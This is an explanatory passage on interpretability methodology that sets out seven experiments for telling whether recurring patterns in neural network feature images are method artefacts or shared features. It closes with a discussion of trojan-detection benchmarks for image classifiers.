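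Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature images alongside other evidence, such as photographs, and using them to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them. When a pattern recurs in the feature images of several units, the hypothesis would be that those units share a feature. A pattern that strongly activates all of them supports this hypothesis only if it also accounts for a substantial part of their responses to photographs.

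## Which experiments tell an artefact from a shared feature?

It takes several experiments to tell an artefact from a shared feature, because most results fit more than one explanation. Seven tests together separate the explanations fairly well. Researchers have used most of them separately, some on image classifiers and some on models of brain cells, but no published study seems to have run all seven on one layer.

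The tests are ordered from new runs of an existing program to changes to the network itself, which is slightly different from their order by computing time. Making feature images for a layer of 512 units, at 2,560 steps per image, takes about 1.3 million passes forwards and backwards through the network. Recording every unit's response to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs takes 50,000 forward passes, and running existing feature images through the network takes only 512. A researcher with little computing power could begin with the last two, or work with a random sample of units.

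### New seeds, optimisers and priors

The researcher makes feature images for the same units several times, changing one thing each time: the random seed, the starting image, the optimiser or the image prior. After each change, the researcher uses the effective number of patterns to check whether the images have become more varied. If the images were alike because the search ended in the same place, changing the seed, starting image or optimiser should make them more varied. If the prior made them alike, only changing the prior should do so. If the units share a feature, the pattern should remain after each of the four changes.

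Leftover starting noise can make the images from short runs differ, so more varied images are not always better. The comparison should also include each unit's final activation, and a change counts against the original images only if the new ones activate their units at least as strongly.

Stable images can also mislead. Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, trained a network to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond, then optimised an image for each of 150 neurons per mouse. The images were stable across different starting points, and they concluded that local maxima were not a problem. But the shared part of their network had only three convolutional layers, so the result may not hold for deep classifiers.

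A single alternative prior is not enough either. Zhou and colleagues point out that researchers design these constraints by hand, which can introduce outside biases, and two similar constraints may share a bias. Blurring and a smoothness penalty, for example, both favour coarse shapes. Comparing a smoothness penalty with fixed wave magnitudes or an image generator would be more informative.

### The cross-activation matrix

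Each entry of the cross-activation matrix is based on aᵢ(xⱼ), the activation of unit i on the image made for unit j. Units differ in how large their activations usually are, so each row needs its own scale:

C[i, j] = (aᵢ(xⱼ) − mᵢ) / (tᵢ − mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is unit i's median activation on photographs, and tᵢ is the level that only one photograph in a thousand exceeds. A value of 0 means a typical response, and 1 means a response as strong as the unit gives to the photographs that activate it most. Without this scaling, a unit with large activations would seem to respond strongly to everything. The raw sums that He and Pugeault compared have this weakness.

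Walker and colleagues measured such a matrix in living mice by showing each of 150 neurons the images made for all of them. Each image consistently produced higher activity in the neuron it was made for. They first gave all the images the same average brightness and contrast, which was sensible because a high-contrast picture may excite many units at once.

However, they scaled each row so that its largest value was 1, which hides how unusual the largest response is. In one mouse's model, only about two of 5,000 photographs (0.04 per cent) produced at least three-quarters of the response to the optimised image. Scaling by responses to photographs keeps this difference visible.

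If unit i responds more strongly to unit j's image than to its own, the search for unit i missed a better image. Many such cases would suggest that the search often fails. A common direction should make almost every unit respond strongly to almost every image, while features that only some units share should produce strong responses within groups of units.

High values between similar-looking images are weak evidence, though, because two nearly identical pictures will usually excite any unit about equally, whatever made them alike. The matrix is more informative for pairs whose images look alike but excite the units differently, perhaps through details too fine to notice, and for pairs whose images look different but excite both units. It can't reveal a better image that no run found.

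### Contrastive objectives

A contrastive objective looks for such an image by rewarding one unit's activation and penalising the others'. Burg, Zenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, did this for groups of neurons in the retina and visual cortex, using networks trained to predict their responses. With r₁ to r_K for the average responses of K groups, the objective for group c is

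J = log [ K · exp(r_c/τ) / (exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_K/τ)) ]

J is 0 when all groups respond equally and approaches log K when the target group responds far more than any other. With a small τ, J mainly penalises the strongest competitor, while with a large τ it penalises the average response.

Burg and colleagues note that trying to excite one neuron while suppressing all the others often fails, because other neurons of the same type respond similarly. This failure is useful for studying recurring patterns, because if no image excites one unit without exciting another, the two probably respond most strongly to the same feature.

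One method sorts neurons into groups by optimising one image per group, moving each neuron to the group whose image excites it most, and repeating until no neuron moves. It then splits a group if the split improves the objective. In 2,448 mouse retinal cells of 17 known types, it found seven groups. The same method could count the distinct patterns in a deep layer using the units' responses instead of the appearance of their images.

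The count would still depend on the model and the run. Burg and colleagues attribute some of the merging of cell types to how poorly their model captures the direction of motion. Eleven further runs gave similar but not identical groups, with a median adjusted Rand index of 0.67, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement.

Another approach removes what the units have in common before the run. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) does this for voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that a scanner measures. It standardises the weights that predict each voxel's response, subtracts an estimate of the average weights across all cortical voxels, and maximises the response predicted by the resulting weights.

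Subtraction can create a difference where there was hardly any. With only two units, subtracting their average leaves two exactly opposite directions, however similar the units were. With five units whose remaining weights have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is always −0.25. Distinct images therefore mean little unless the target still responds strongly. The useful comparison is between the target's activation on the contrastive image and on its ordinary feature image:

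- If the contrastive image excites the target more, the ordinary search missed a better and more distinct image, which is optimisation collapse.
- If it excites the target about as much, the ordinary objective had little reason to prefer either image.
- If it excites the target much less, the recurring pattern is important for the unit's strongest responses.

A contrastive run may also suppress the other units with fine noise instead of different content. Shifting and rotating the finished image should show whether this has happened.

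### Responses to photographs

The most direct test of a shared feature is the correlation between the units' activations on ordinary photographs. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, computed this correlation for AlexNet-like networks over the whole ImageNet validation set:

c = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y)

X and Y are the two units' activations, μ and σ are their averages and standard deviations, and E is the average over photographs and, in convolutional layers, over positions. Correlation could miss some relationships, so Li and colleagues also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one activation reduces uncertainty about the other. When they matched units between two networks, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer were the same under both measures.

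Another test compares the photographs that excite each unit most. Two unrelated units would share, on average, only 0.2 of their top 100 photographs out of 50,000. If the units share a feature, their top photographs should overlap heavily, and their activations should be much more correlated than those of other pairs in the layer. If only the method made the images alike, the correlation should be no higher than usual.

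But a common direction can make images almost identical while the correlation stays low. In the earlier example of 512 channels that contribute equally to one direction, the best activation vectors have a cosine of 0.95 when that direction has 101 times the variance of the others. The correlation between any two channels is then only

(100/512) / (1 + 100/512) ≈ 0.16

A low correlation doesn't prove that the search or the prior made the visualisations look alike. A small positive correlation between nearly all pairs in the layer would suggest a common direction.

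Two units can also correlate highly only because they respond to different features that usually appear together, such as dogs' eyes and muzzles. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) describes a way to separate such features when labelling a single unit. For each photograph that activates the unit strongly, the method finds a similar one that activates it less than average, and a model that handles both images and text describes the difference.

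The same pairs of photographs could help compare two units. If both activations fall when the muzzle is missing, the units probably share a response to muzzles. If only one falls, the units respond to different parts of the face.

### Incoming and outgoing weights

A unit's incoming weights determine how it combines the activations in the layer below. If two units' incoming weight vectors point in nearly the same direction, the units compute nearly the same thing, apart from their thresholds. The lengths of the vectors matter less, because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged.

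Weights alone can be misleading because some inputs vary more than others. If w₁ and w₂ are the two lists of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations below, the correlation between the units before their ReLUs is

ρ = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

In the earlier example of two units with weights of 0.9 on a common direction and 0.44 on a direction of their own, the cosine between the weights is 0.81 but ρ is 0.98. The gap can be larger. If two channels in the layer below always have the same activation, and one unit takes its input from the first and the other from the second, the cosine between their weights is 0 but the units respond identically. Comparing the cosine with ρ shows how much of the similarity comes from the units' own weights and how much from inputs that vary together.

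Negative weights need attention because feature images rarely show their effects. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, give the example of a banana feature that should ignore ducks' bills. Two units might both respond to yellow curves, but only one might have negative weights that exclude bills. Activation maximisation could still produce an image of a banana for both units.

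Hamblin, Saha and colleagues look for such cases by searching for photographs that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. They multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the unit's activation, then add up the positive and negative products separately. Large totals of both kinds mean that inhibition is cancelling excitation.

However, a network may represent more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition). Negative weights may then cancel interference from features unrelated to the unit, so a difference in negative weights only suggests that two units distinguish different things.

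Outgoing weights show how the next layer uses each unit. Two units with the same responses but opposite outgoing weights would push later units in opposite directions. Units with different responses but similar outgoing weights may be alternatives, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads.

### Networks with random weights

Running the same program on a copy of the network with random weights shows what the method produces when the network has learned nothing. If the same pattern recurs, the architecture, optimiser, objective or prior is enough to create it. Checkerboards and round spots might appear in such a network, but a dog's face should not unless the prior supplies it.

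The comparison should cover the images' content as well as their effective number of patterns. Images from a random network may all look like noise, so they would be alike for a different reason than images from the trained network that all contain dogs' faces. Deep layers of a random network can also have unusually small activations or gradients, so the same step size may barely change the image.

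A second version of the control shuffles only the weights into the target layer and keeps the trained layers below it. If the shuffled units still produce dogs' faces, the faces come from the earlier layers and the objective, and are little evidence of what each unit has learned. This could well happen, given that Olah and colleagues found meaningful images for many random directions.

Comparing separately trained networks tests whether a pattern is peculiar to one training run. Li and colleagues trained four networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For some units in the first layer, the best match in another network had a correlation near 1, but for others it was only about 0.3. The average best-match correlation was highest in the first and fifth convolutional layers and lowest in the fourth. A pattern that recurs in only one of several such networks would be hard to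 attribute to the prior alone, while one that recurs in all of them could come from the data, the architecture or the method.

### Removing the pattern

The last test removes the recurring pattern from the activations and measures how much worse the network performs. Let d be the pattern's direction in activation space, with length 1. One way to estimate it is to average the activations for photographs that contain the pattern, subtract the average for photographs that do not, and rescale the result. With h for a photograph's activations and m for the layer's average, the altered activations are

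h′ = h − ((h − m) · d) d

One experiment sets the amount of the pattern in the network's activations to its average and leaves every other direction alone. If the pattern is a dog's face and the network relies on it, accuracy should fall mainly for dogs and other animals. If the pattern is an artefact of the method, accuracy should fall no more than it does after the same change to a random direction with equal variance. Without that comparison the test proves little, because changing any strong direction this way gives later layers activations they have never received, which can itself lower accuracy.

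*SALVE* carries out a similar experiment on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise ten classes. A sparse autoencoder supplies the features, and the program weakens one by shrinking the final layer's weights:

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here c is the feature's contribution to the activation that the weight multiplies, and α sets the strength of the change. Weakening the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly affected the other classes.

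The "tower" feature responded to both churches and column-shaped petrol pumps, but weakening it reduced accuracy only for the pumps. *SALVE* suggests this is because churches have other distinguishing features, such as steeples and stained glass. The network can therefore use a feature to recognise a class without needing it, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the pattern is an artefact.

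Accuracy is also slow to show an effect. For churches, it stayed level as α grew, then fell sharply past a threshold. Recording the class logit as well would reveal a decline before accuracy falls.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Optimisation collapse | Objective or prior | Common direction | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, start or optimiser | Pattern changes | Pattern stays | Pattern stays | Pattern stays |
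| New prior | Pattern may change | Pattern changes | Pattern mostly stays | Pattern stays |
| Cross-activation matrix | Some units prefer another unit's image | High values for many pairs | High values for nearly all pairs | Blocks of high values |
| Contrastive image | Distinct and stronger | Distinct and about as strong | Distinct but weaker | Much weaker, or none |
| Correlation on photographs | Usual for the layer | Usual for the layer | Slightly positive for most pairs | High within the group |
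| Incoming weights | No special similarity | No special similarity | ρ may exceed the cosine | High ρ |
| Random weights | Pattern may remain | Pattern may remain | Pattern usually changes | Pattern disappears |
| Removal | Little loss | Little loss | Loss in many classes | Loss in classes with the pattern |

These are tendencies, and results will often fall between two columns. Training data has no column of its own because it affects the images through common directions and shared features. Separating its effect requires retraining the network on different photographs or labels.

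### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. Units A and B are in the same deep layer, and both feature images show a dog's face. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two units' images have a similarity of 0.90, and images from repeated runs on A alone have a similarity of 0.92. Changing the seed, starting image, optimiser and prior lowers these figures to 0.87 and 0.89. The two units' images are still almost as similar as two images of A, so the method's settings do not explain the likeness.

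On photographs, both units have a median activation of 0. One photograph in a thousand activates A above 10, and one in a thousand activates B above 20. The researcher then makes a contrastive image that excites A and suppresses B.

| | A's image | B's image | Contrastive image for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of A | 16 | 15 | 6 |
| Activation of B | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| A, scaled | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
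| B, scaled | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Units A and B both respond more strongly to either feature image than to almost any photograph, and each responds most strongly to its own. When the image for A must also leave B inactive, A loses more than 60 per cent of its activation. The two units' activations on photographs have a correlation of 0.80, and 40 of their top 100 photographs are the same. A shared feature is the best explanation for these results.

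Suppose instead that A's activation on the contrastive image is 18 rather than 6, with everything else unchanged. The contrastive image then excites A more than the dog's face does and leaves B almost inactive. The ordinary search did not find this image, so the feature images look alike at least partly because of optimisation collapse. The correlation is still 0.80, so the units do respond alike to photographs, but their feature images were poor evidence of that.

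If only the correlation changes, from 0.80 to 0.05, the units still share their strongest stimulus and many of their top photographs, but that shared response explains little of how they respond to the other photographs.

### Several causes at once

More than one of these explanations can be true, and some lead to others. For example, if many units respond to dogs' faces because the training set has many dogs, those units vary together and create a common direction, which the usual objective then exaggerates.

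To estimate how much each cause contributes, a researcher can change two of them separately and together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average similarity between a layer's feature images is:

| | Usual prior | Weaker prior |
|---|---|---|
| Usual search | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Better search | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Improving the search lowers the similarity by 0.10 under the usual prior and by 0.20 under the weaker one, for an average of 0.15. Weakening the prior lowers it by 0.15 with the original search and by 0.25 with the improved one, for an average of 0.20. The two averages add up to the full drop of 0.35. Averaging over both orders of making the changes gives each change's Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint effect between its causes.

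If unrelated images have a similarity of 0.05 under the same measure, the original excess was 0.55. The search accounts for about 27 per cent of it and the prior for about 36 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent is an upper limit on the network's share, because some or all of it may come from faults that the better search and the weaker prior still have.

Any further similarity that whitening removes should not count as an artefact, because it may include real overlap between units.

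### Networks with planted features

All these tests would be easier to trust if researchers had tried them on networks where they knew which patterns were artefacts and which were shared features. In the closest work, researchers plant trojans, hidden rules that make a network choose a particular class whenever a trigger appears in the input. A good visualisation of that class should then reveal the trigger.

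Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Four were triggered by a small picture, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were triggered by a visual style, such as jaguar fur, and four by an ordinary object, such as a fork, which made the network label the photograph "cicada". The researchers planted the trojans by training the network for two more epochs with a few altered or relabelled photographs, about one in 3,000 for each picture or style and one in 1,500 for each object. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

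They then applied nine visualisation methods, using each to make 100 images per trojan and keeping the ten with the best scores. For each method, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. With the best method, people chose correctly 49 per cent of the time on average, and no method reliably revealed the styles.

The results of activation maximisation depended heavily on how the program represented the image. Feature images in the usual Fourier form were among the least useful, while those from a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, were among the most useful. Both sets of images targeted the same class outputs of the network being studied, so the representation can determine whether a real feature is visible. That is a strong reason to vary the representation when testing a recurring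 pattern.

Images of hidden units were less useful than images of the class output. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each unit in the penultimate layer and chose the ten that raised the target class's output most. They suggest that a trigger usually depends on a combination of units, and that single units also bring in irrelevant features.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a follow-up in which one entry beat the 49 per cent record. The organisers also challenged entrants to name four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

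| Entry | Method | Triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Search for natural image patches | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Activation maximisation with weak priors | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimised trigger, refined by a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Sensitivity to concepts described in words | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Image generator trained to produce triggers | 4 of 4 |

Prototype Generation is the most relevant entry because it uses activation maximisation. It replaced the logit with a cosine objective after finding that the logit tended to hide subtle features behind stronger ones learned in ordinary training, but this reduced the tendency without eliminating it. In this network, at least, a strong pattern in a feature image could hide a weaker feature that the researchers knew was there.

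The two entries that found all four triggers, TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, both compared the altered network with an ordinary ImageNet network. TextCAVs looked for concepts that affected the altered network but not the ordinary one, and RFLA-Gen2 compared how the two networks confused classes. RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD both penalised triggers that resembled the target class, much as a contrastive objective penalises responses from other units. A researcher studying recurring patterns has no pattern-free copy of the network to compare against, which may make success harder.

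Casper, Li and colleagues warn that trojans may be easier to find than ordinary faults because planting them creates unusually strong associations. The benchmark also concerns class outputs and tests whether a method can find one feature, not whether it can tell a shared feature from an artefact.

Running all seven tests on two kinds of altered network would show how often each test is wrong, but no one seems to have published such a comparison. The first kind has a planted artefact, like the ResNet-50 in which Geirhos and colleagues gave 512 units nearly identical feature images. Changing the starting image would not expose this artefact, but measuring the units' correlations on photographs would, because they would show no matching increase. The second kind would need a planted shared feature, for example from extra training that makes 100 units in one layer respond to the same small picture.
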